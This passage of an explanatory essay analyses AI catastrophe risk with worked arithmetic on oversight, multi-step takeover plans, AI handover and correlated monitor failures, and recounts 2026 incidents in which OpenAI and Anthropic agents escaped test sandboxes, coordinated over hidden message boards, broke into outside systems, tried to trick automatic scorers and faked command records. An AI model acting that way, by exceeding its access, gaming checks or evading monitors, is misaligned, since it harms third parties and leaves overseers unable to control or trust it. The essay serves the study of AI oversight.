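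Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more, so they spend more on safety. Risk might then rise at first and fall later. Thorstad objects that in the model the danger comes from consumption, while most people who fear extinction blame technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth may also be able to deflect one towards it. And each country would rather let the others pay, so all may spend too little.

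Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) revised the model in *Existential Risk and Growth* so that technology raises the risk directly and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. They show that risk can still fall quickly enough for its sum over time to be finite, if additional consumption loses its value fast enough as people grow richer. They believe that this version escapes Thorstad's criticism. It addresses his point about technology, but not his doubt that real governments would choose the safer path, because the result assumes a planner who makes good choices.

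For survival alone, a gradual decline in risk would work as well as a sudden drop. If the risk per century started at one in six and halved every century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 70%. The risk would have to fall by only 0.7% a year, but it would have to keep falling. After ten centuries it would be about a thousandth of what it is now, and Thorstad is right that nobody has shown what would push it down that far.

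### Could AI take over the work of keeping AI safe?

Thorstad explicitly leaves out the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period. *Time of perils*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the researcher Carl Shulman's reasons for expecting risk to approach zero. AI systems that share human aims could block threats from systems that don't, and could enforce treaties for billions of years.

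A more immediate proposal is to hand safety work to AI systems once they have earned enough trust. Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* describes a broad family of such strategies, which use future AI labour to help humanity solve the alignment problem without first needing a breakthrough by human researchers. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, considers going further and letting AI systems manage other risks, make strategic decisions and do virtually all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors. Redwood expects that people will be unable to control sufficiently capable systems and so may at some point have to rely on trustworthy ones.

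The systems would have to be good enough at aligning the next generation of AI, buying time and making decisions, and they could not be secretly working against the people who rely on them. Redwood thinks it safest to hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI companies have in effect accepted that they will need to hand over to AI once it can improve itself, but warns that the only available solution may still be a bad one.

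A handover replaces a continuing risk with a one-time risk, if it works as hoped. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and otherwise removes the danger completely. The example's continuing risk of 1 in 274 a year adds up to 3.6% over ten years and 31% over a century. It reaches 10% at about 29 years, so the handover is the safer choice only over longer periods than that. Waiting may also improve the odds of the handover, which is a reason to use the early years to test the systems that would take over.

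But the danger may not end with one handover, because each generation of AI would have to align the next. If every handover carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, a hundred of them would carry a total risk of 63%. If each generation halved the risk of the following handover, the total would stay below 2%. The arithmetic is the same as for yearly risks. A flaw in the first trusted system could also pass to all its successors, in which case the first handover would largely decide the outcome.

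### What if risk rises with capability?

Yampolskiy expects the annual risk to rise because more capable AI can do more damage and is harder to control. *Designing for perpetual control* raises the possibility that only a tiny fraction of the ways a self-modifying machine could change are safe, but doesn't estimate the fraction. One commenter replies that greater intelligence also brings more ways to deal with the risks, and calls the balance very uncertain.

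Even if the risk of catastrophe falls every year, it may not fall fast enough to prevent one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a case in which danger grows over time as (1 + t)^k, while better policies and tools divide it by (1 + t)². If k is 0.5, the total risk over all years is finite. If k is 1.5, the annual risk still falls, but so slowly that catastrophe is eventually certain.

They also distinguish the risk of living with a technology from the risk of developing it. If the technology already in use is dangerous, halting progress leaves that danger in place forever. If each new step is dangerous, as in Russian roulette, halting avoids the risk from all the remaining steps. AI probably carries both kinds of risk. A ban on new models would avoid the risk of the next release, but agents already in use could keep making dangerous attempts.

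Even a slow trend in annual risk makes a large difference over many years. The table starts from the example's annual risk of 1 in 274 and shows the effect of the expected number of catastrophes per year rising or falling by 5% annually.

| Trend | Risk over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 5% a year | 4.5% | 53% | over 99.9% | certain |
| Constant | 3.6% | 17% | 31% | certain |
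| Falls 5% a year | 2.9% | 6.5% | 7% | 7% |

After ten years, the three paths are almost impossible to tell apart, because a decade without a catastrophe is by far the most likely outcome on each. Optimists and pessimists could both see a safe decade as confirming their forecasts. The factors that make up the annual risk would provide better evidence, especially whether miss rates are falling faster than dangerous attempts are increasing.

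## Does one missed failure have to be a catastrophe?

The argument that oversight must never fail rests on the assumption that a single miss is enough to cause a catastrophe. In the formula for expected catastrophes, this means the share of misses that become catastrophes is close to 100%. In practice, that share depends on how much harm an AI system can do before people notice, and on whether they can still undo the harm.

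### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, describes a setting in which no small number of decisions matters much. People care only about an AI system's average behaviour over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts making bad decisions, the developers retrain it on those decisions, and its behaviour changes before anything irreversible happens. In this setting, AI systems cannot quickly seize control from people or corrupt the training process.

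In Christiano's definition of the stakes, ρ (rho) is the most damage a single decision can do, and k is the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect. Their product, ρk, is the damage that AI can do before people correct it, and the stakes are low if ρk is small compared with everything at risk. Suppose a customer-service agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, each of which can lose the company at most $10, and retraining takes 30 days. The damage before correction is at most $300,000, which a large company can survive. If one of those decisions could destroy the company, good behaviour on average would not be enough.

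Christiano wants the total loss over T decisions, compared with a well-aligned system, to grow no faster than ρk√T. A hundred times as many decisions would then allow only about ten times the loss, so the average loss per decision would shrink. Mathematicians can prove such a limit for some simple learning problems, but Christiano has only informal reasons to expect it for neural networks.

He divides alignment into a low-stakes problem and the problem of "handling catastrophes". He starts with low stakes because he can define them precisely, and he doesn't claim that the real world is low-stakes. But his definition also suggests that a missed failure could be made survivable by limiting what any one action can do or by correcting errors sooner.

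Neither helps with damage that nobody recognises. Christiano imagines a world whose safeguards force every big change to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. Even in that world, AI could cause enormous trouble if people could not understand the steps.

### When could AI take over?

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith focuses on what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly an AI's ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. The "first critical try" in Yudkowsky's argument is then the first time that AI has this advantage. From that point, survival depends on what the AI chooses to do, because people can no longer stop it.

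A critical try is not necessarily alarming. Carlsmith points out that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making one, since they could not learn from a fatal poisoning. They drink anyway because poison is very unlikely. Carlsmith also distinguishes four positions from which AI could take over.

| Who could take over | What a takeover requires | Can people avoid this position? |
|---|---|---|
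| One agent without help from other agents | That agent tries | Yes, if the rest of the world stays powerful enough relative to every single agent |
| A group of agents able to coordinate | They all try, and they coordinate | Harder, but people could block coordination or rely less on AI agents to restrain other agents |
| Many agents acting separately within a short period | They all seek power at about the same time | Hardest, because blocking coordination is not enough |
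| Many agents acting separately over a long period | They all seek power at some point in that period | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks people should work to ensure that no single agent can ever take over, but restraining one superintelligent agent may require others. For example, if people can't understand what an AI assistant is doing, they may need a second AI agent to monitor it. Even if neither agent could then take over alone, the two might manage it together. Carlsmith expects that AI agents will eventually be able to take over together if development continues unabated. He also lists ways to avoid or delay this, such as using AI tools that are not agents, relying on technology that people can verify, and denying agents private channels of communication.

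Agents might also act at the same time without agreeing to. A war or natural disaster could give many of them the same opportunity, or one agent's visible attempt could prompt others to join. If two agents escape six months apart, however, people may regain full control before the second escape.

A single miss is therefore enough for a catastrophe only when one agent could take over alone. In the other three positions, several agents have to misbehave and oversight has to fail to stop enough of them. But Carlsmith counts any number of copies of a model that share the same goal as one agent, which makes this less reassuring. He also notes that the advantage may arrive gradually, with each new system more likely to succeed than the last. The share of misses that become catastrophes would then rise over time rather than jump from zero to one.

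One commenter objects that people could lose control even if no AI system had such an advantage. They might start a process, such as automating research, and fail to stop it if it goes badly. This resembles Christiano's gradual decline more than a takeover.

### Will people learn enough from weaker systems?

People will make many attempts to control AI before any system is powerful enough to take over. Carlsmith points out that they can learn from every failure short of an existential catastrophe, including when they catch an AI system trying to seize power. Engineers have also succeeded at very hard things on the first try. They landed people on the moon by first working in safer settings similar enough to teach them what they needed to know.

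The usual answer is that lessons from weaker AI may not carry over. Unlike a rocket, an AI system with goals of its own might behave well in tests so that people will deploy it, then wait to act until nobody could stop it. Carlsmith considers it particularly important that AI systems might work against people's attempts to learn their motives.

If that is right, people learn more from bad behaviour in tests than from good behaviour. A system that tries to escape reveals a flaw that developers can study, but a clean record could come from either a safe system or one that is waiting to misbehave. Learning from many tries therefore depends on weaker systems failing visibly and developers taking those failures seriously.

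Carlsmith expects many near-term safety cases to rest on the claim that a system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Relying on that claim is also a critical try, because developers may misjudge what the system can do, and that mistake could be fatal.

### How likely is a long plan to go unnoticed?

An AI system that could not take over in one move would need a plan with several steps, and oversight could catch it at any of them. Suppose a plan needs m steps, and c is the chance that oversight catches a step after missing all the earlier ones. Then:

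**chance that the whole plan goes unnoticed = (1 − c)^m**

This is the same multiplication as for yearly risk, except that the plan has to get past oversight at every step. If a plan needs ten steps and oversight has a 30% chance of catching each one, the chance that the plan goes undetected is 0.7^10, or about 3%. So a monitor that misses 70% of individual steps would still stop about 97% of such plans. The table gives other invented cases.

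| Steps in the plan | Oversight catches 10% of steps | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% of plans go unnoticed | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 34% | 13% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% | 3% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 12% | 0.08% | 0.0001% |

At a 3% miss rate, oversight would catch about 34 ten-step plans, on average, before missing one. Each catch would give developers a chance to fix a weakness.

The calculation is too optimistic if some steps look innocent. An agent that rents a server or writes a script may be doing ordinary work. If no monitor could flag six of the ten steps, it has only four chances to catch the plan, and 24% of plans go unnoticed. The calculation is also too optimistic if the monitor misses whole kinds of plan. Suppose it would recognise every step of 30% of plans and no step of the rest. It would then miss 70% of plans, even though it still catches 30% of steps.

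The order and speed of the steps also matter. If the third step does the irreversible damage, 34% of plans reach that point unnoticed, and catching them later doesn't help. If the agent works so fast that alarms about the last five steps arrive only after it has finished, 17% of plans succeed.

Finally, somebody has to act on the alarm. If oversight detects 30% of steps but staff respond to only a third of the alarms, the chance of stopping a plan is 10% per step, and 35% of ten-step plans succeed.

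### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. None caused a catastrophe, but they show how long overseers took to notice real failures.

The largest incident began inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, though many of them had permission to do neither. They first reached the internet on 26 May, and one of OpenAI's teams observed some of this activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on duty decided the test could continue.

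In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. The security team rebuilt the service. This also erased the agents' message board, which the leaders of the response did not know existed. By 8 July, the agents had set up a new board and regained internet access. On 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the decisive alarm on 19 July, eight days after the break-in and 54 days after the agents first reached the internet. Software engineer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) describes the discovery, in which OpenAI asked to have some stolen credentials cancelled and learned that someone had already cancelled them.

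Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI says its products and its customers' data were unaffected.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the new message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI had meant to keep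 these agents apart, so the attack is a direct warning about one of Carlsmith's proposed defences.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found six runs in which models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The earliest run took place in April, at least 12 weeks before staff found it. Anthropic and an outside testing company had left internet access open by mistake and had told the models that they had none.

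Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and it used credentials stolen from one company to go further into that company's systems. The public site hosting the software removed it automatically after about an hour. In the third, a model broke into a company's application but stopped when it recognised that the target was real. The older model in the most serious case had also recognised that its target was real, but carried on.

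On 19 June, Australian time, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. It obtained non-public files from a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from documents released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an inbox for tips from the public. The agency read the email the next day and took the portal offline on 15 September.

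OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the agency rated the impact as low. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

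In another episode, independent researchers found about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German software wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this publicly.

### Did oversight recover or fail?

An optimist can see these incidents as failures that people survived and corrected. OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack and delayed training runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that the two companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed safeguards, and that most are not known to have caused tangible harm. If so, only a very small share of current misses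 cause serious harm, let alone catastrophe.

The agents in the three main cases also ran without the full set of safeguards that protect public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked its models' behaviour, and OpenAI makes a similar claim about the Hugging Face attack in its technical report. The METR and Redwood investigators did not check OpenAI's claim, because their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their investigation.

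A pessimist can answer that oversight repeatedly missed what it was meant to catch. OpenAI's staff had warnings in May and June but let the work continue, and their July fix lasted only days. Retrospective reviews uncovered the Medicare breach and all three of Anthropic's cases long after anyone could have stopped them. In each case, an agent able to do irreversible harm within a week would have had time to do it.

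Little harm followed even though oversight often missed the danger or noticed it late, so the optimist and the pessimist are each partly right. The damage stayed small largely because of what the agents could do and were trying to do. People recovered, but they would need to notice problems much sooner if agents could quickly do irreversible harm.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case that society can withstand such failures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compared AI with electricity and the internet, and rejected the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. After the break-ins, they updated their argument in a September 2026 essay in their newsletter of the same name.

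They don't think an agent escaping its restrictions is catastrophic in itself. An escaped agent still needs a way to cause serious harm, so they want society to identify the dangers and defend against each one. They consider cyberattacks urgent because agents can carry them out on their own, and they also recommend defences against biological and military risks. These defences matter because a company's controls can't stop malicious people who use their own AI systems.

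For agents that companies run themselves, Kapoor and Narayanan favour *AI control*, meaning measures outside the model, over further efforts to align it. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they don't consider control solved, and they expect it to keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how companies organise their work on control.

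Kapoor and Narayanan also expect AI's dangers to become visible gradually, which they call the "continuity hypothesis". They think the 2026 incidents support it, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. Even fairly small harms caused a fierce public reaction. Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether this will change how companies behave, and admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how fast AI could improve at cyberattacks.

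The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects much of this view in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response to the original 2025 essay. The group disputes the claims that control is enough without alignment and that society can set some risks aside because they are speculative or not yet immediate. If AI improves faster than institutions can adapt, defences designed for one generation of AI may be obsolete when the next arrives.

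Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gives a more specific warning in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published shortly before Kapoor and Narayanan's September essay. Six months earlier, the typical known case was a single agent cheating on its own test. Compared with that, she writes, the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be capable of running a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They could then weaken its monitoring and recruit newer models while the company handed them more of its work. This is her judgement, and she doesn't predict a takeover within six months.

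Cotra's scenario has many steps, but the early ones make the later ones harder to catch. If oversight had a 30% chance of catching each of the first two steps and the agents then disabled the oversight, 49% of such plans would succeed, no matter how many steps remained. In the ten-step example, where oversight kept working throughout, only 3% succeeded.

She also gives a reason to doubt that the agents' poor concealment is reassuring. In July, they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained faked records of commands. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The tracks they left are therefore weak evidence of how well they could hide from human investigators if they tried.

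## How far do several layers lower the requirement?

A long plan is hard to hide because each step gives oversight another chance to catch it. Developers can gain a similar advantage on a single step by having several safeguards check it. If a dangerous attempt has to get past all of them, each one can be much less reliable than the combined system. How much less depends on how often they miss the same attempts.

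### The Swiss cheese model

Defence in depth began as a military idea and is now common wherever accidents could be disastrous. In its best-known image, from the psychologist James Reason, each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese, and the holes are the conditions under which it fails. An accident happens only when holes in every slice line up. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of nuclear power, where operators need reliable plants but also surveillance and emergency plans in case something goes wrong. Dung and Mai favour the same approach for AI because they doubt that any single technique can provide the level of safety needed for catastrophic risks.

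The image doesn't show how many attempts get through. For three layers, the answer is:

**share of attempts that all three miss = m₁ × m₂ × m₃**

Here m₁ is the first layer's miss rate, m₂ is the second layer's miss rate on attempts the first missed, and m₃ is the third layer's miss rate on attempts the first two missed. This formula always holds. The layers are *independent* if each does as well on attempts the others missed as on attempts in general.

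Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attempts together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. In the earlier example of 365 dangerous attempts a year, one such layer would miss about 37 a year, and all three would miss about one every three years. A fourth layer would lower the miss rate to 0.01%. If one miss in 1,000 became a catastrophe, keeping the annual risk below 1 in 10,000 would require a 99.97% success rate. The four layers together would exceed that, although each one stops only 90% of attempts.

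Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten techniques would fail together only once in ten billion times. But if they always failed in the same conditions, they would fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

### The beta-factor model

Most real safeguards fall between these extremes. Reliability engineers often use the *beta-factor model* to estimate how much protection is lost. It divides each layer's failures into two kinds. A fraction β (beta) comes from shared causes, which make every layer fail at once, and the rest affect each layer separately. If n layers each have a miss rate of m, then approximately:

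**share of attempts that all n layers miss = βm + ((1 − β)m)ⁿ**

Suppose again that three layers each miss 10% of attempts, and that a tenth of each layer's misses have a cause shared by all three. The shared causes let 1% of attempts past all three layers. Each layer misses another 9% independently, so all three miss a further 0.09³ of attempts, or about 0.07%. The total is about 1.07%, more than ten times the 0.1% that would get past independent layers.

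| Fraction of misses with a shared cause | Two layers | Three layers | Five layers | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 1.08% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 1.81% | 1.07% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 5.01% | 5.00% | 5.00% |

Adding layers cannot lower the combined miss rate below βm. When a tenth of misses have a shared cause, adding seven layers to the original three lowers the rate only from 1.07% to 1%. Keeping three layers and removing nine-tenths of the shared causes lowers it to about 0.2%. Halving each layer's miss rate to 5% would cut the combined rate to an eighth if the three layers were independent, but only to about half if a tenth of their misses had a shared cause.

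The model is crude because a real shared cause may disable two layers and leave a third working. It is mainly useful for showing how small β has to be. If each layer misses 10%, reaching the 99.97% in the example requires shared causes to account for less than 0.3% of each layer's misses.

### Why separately built safeguards fail together

Some shared causes are physical. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one pattern of vibration affected all three parts of a system designed to survive the loss of one. But safeguards that share no parts can also fail together, because some cases are hard for all of them.

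Suppose 90% of dangerous attempts are easy to recognise, and each of three layers misses 5% of these. The other 10% are hard, and each layer misses 55% of them. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Suppose also that whether one layer misses a given attempt doesn't affect whether the others do. All three layers still miss about 1.7% of attempts, 17 times the 0.1% expected if every attempt had the same 10% chance of getting past each layer. Nearly all of the attempts that get past all three are hard ones.

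*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers had proposed running several versions of a critical program and accepting the majority's answer, which works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

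Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But the programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, and eight failed together on some cases. The students had named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest. Knight and Leveson suggest that people working alone tend to make the same mistakes, such as mishandling values at the edge of a permitted range.

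Redundancy still helped a great deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 7 in 10,000 for single programs and 4 in 100,000 for three programs voting together, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently, the failure rate with voting would have been at most about 1.5 in a million, so assuming independence would have underestimated it by a factor of more than twenty.

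Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, who blamed their result on casual programming by students and argued that a more rigorous process would remove most shared faults. They point out that their programs failed less often than his group's did in the experiments with available failure rates. A NASA-led team later tested 20 programs written by a process close to the one he recommended, and also had to reject the assumption that the programs failed independently. The departure from independence was smaller in that test, where three programs voting together failed about twice as often as they would have if their failures had been independent.

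Testing may not remove the shared faults either. Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They think the people who design tests are likely to make the same mistakes that programmers commonly make. The same could happen in AI oversight if a company's test cases leave out the kinds of attempt that its monitors don't recognise. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

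Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with AI-written programs in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. Single programs that passed a basic check were fully correct 88% of the time, and groups of five voting together were fully correct 91% of the time. That gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values.

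Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so giving one model two sets of instructions may not provide two layers. Failures could also look more varied than they were. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying mistake. Nogueira and colleagues didn't test the largest models, and they used contest problems, which are tidier than most real software, though they argue that tidier problems should have made independence easier to achieve.

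### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Developers also combine methods for training AI systems to behave well. Dung and Mai examined seven of these methods in a study published in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI in 2026.

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses ratings from another AI model, which follows written principles.
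- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor and relies on it to do better than its teacher.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed kind of system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals.
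- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result.

For each technique, they considered seven conditions that might make it fail. Developers may refuse to accept its *safety tax*, meaning the added expense or loss of performance it brings. AI may become extremely capable or improve in a sudden jump. Systems may learn early in training to deceive people about their aims. They may also collude with the systems meant to check them. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may cause bad behaviour in many other areas, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Judging an answer may be no easier than producing it. Finally, good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations.

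"Yes" in the table means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable to that condition.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
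| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit easily into current training, but they share nearly all their weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows in the table, and human feedback differs only in that it is safe from collusion, because no AI system does the rating. A developer who used all three would have much less protection than one might expect from three methods.

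Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. A deceptive system may fool the people who examine its internal workings, but an opponent in a debate might expose it. Representation engineering may still work in most of the conditions that would undermine debate. The only problem they share is new situations, which affect every technique in the table except Scientist AI. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or fits into how companies train their models.

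By the same table, Scientist AI and representation engineering would cover all seven conditions between them. But if companies won't adopt Scientist AI because of its safety tax (it performs worse than its rivals), that leaves only representation engineering, with both of its weaknesses. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects, which face less competitive pressure, may be better placed to develop techniques with a safety tax.

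The ratings are the authors' tentative judgements rather than measurements, and they aren't always consistent. In the text, the authors describe iterated amplification as open to deception and collusion, but in the table they rate it as open to neither. A "yes" means only that there is a real chance of failure in that condition. Two techniques with the same weakness might fail together every time or hardly ever, so nobody can work out a beta factor by counting the entries.

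Dung and Mai also set aside monitoring, adversarial testing and governance, so their results are only indirectly about oversight. In the formula for expected catastrophes, training mainly affects the number of dangerous attempts, while monitoring affects the share that gets through. They consider the methods they left out promising because these work so differently from training. For example, a sandbox that blocks all network traffic doesn't depend on the agent inside being honest.

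### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Many layers of AI oversight are AI models, so it matters whether different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

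Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also had nine models judge other models' answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family at 71% correct and a more capable model from another family at 67%, although the two scored 41% and 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test. A monitor with the same bias might be too lenient towards agents that reason as it does.

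More recent models show the problem too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right on 91–93% of pairs in one set of tests, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together.

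The correlation gives a rough idea of what a second monitor would add. If two monitors each miss a share m of attempts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, then:

**share of attempts that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)**

Two monitors that each missed 8% of attempts would together miss 0.64% if their misses were independent, but about 4.8% if their misses had a correlation of 0.56. In the second case, the second monitor would stop fewer than half of the attempts that got past the first, even though it would catch 92% of all attempts.

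A second model from another company may still share the first model's errors. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as similar between leading models from different providers as between models from the same provider. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a checker from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the model it was checking than one from the same family did, though the experiment was small. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and much weaker ones had a correlation of only 0.07, so a weaker model can be a more useful second opinion than another strong one.

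People's errors may be less correlated than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. Those models are old, and forecasting is very different from spotting dangerous commands, but the comparison is a reason to keep some human judgement among the layers.

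With more than two layers, comparing them in pairs is not enough to show how many attempts get past all of them. For example, three layers might face four equally common kinds of attempt and each miss two. In one arrangement, all three layers miss the first kind, and each also misses a different one of the other three. In another, all three layers catch the first kind, and a different pair of layers misses each of the other three. In both arrangements, each layer misses 50% of attempts, and 25% get past both layers in any pair. But 25% of attempts get past all three layers in the first arrangement, and none do in the second.

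In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same mathematics problem. This happened on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, compared with the roughly 2% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. The exact rate is uncertain because it rests on 17 problems, but it resembles the limit at which adding more layers stops helping in the beta-factor model.

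Many of these experiments test voting, but oversight doesn't have to work that way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions. If any layer can block an action by itself, a dangerous attempt gets through only when all of them miss it, so a safeguard with a veto can be valuable even when the others would outvote it.

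None of these studies measured whether monitors miss the same dangerous attempts by AI agents. Their results make it implausible that monitors fail independently, but a developer can't use them to determine a beta factor.

### What the layers of AI oversight share

Inside an AI company, the clearest shared cause of failure across layers is the base model. The same model may write the code, review it and monitor the session, with the same blind spots each time. Giving the copies different instructions helps only if it leads them to notice different things.

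Layers can also fail together because they rely on the same logs. A software monitor, the people who read flagged sessions and the investigators who come later may all work from the same records. If 1% of dangerous attempts leave no usable record, all three will miss at least that 1%, however good they are. The problem is worse if people see only the sessions that the software has flagged, because they can then correct false alarms but can't catch anything the software missed.

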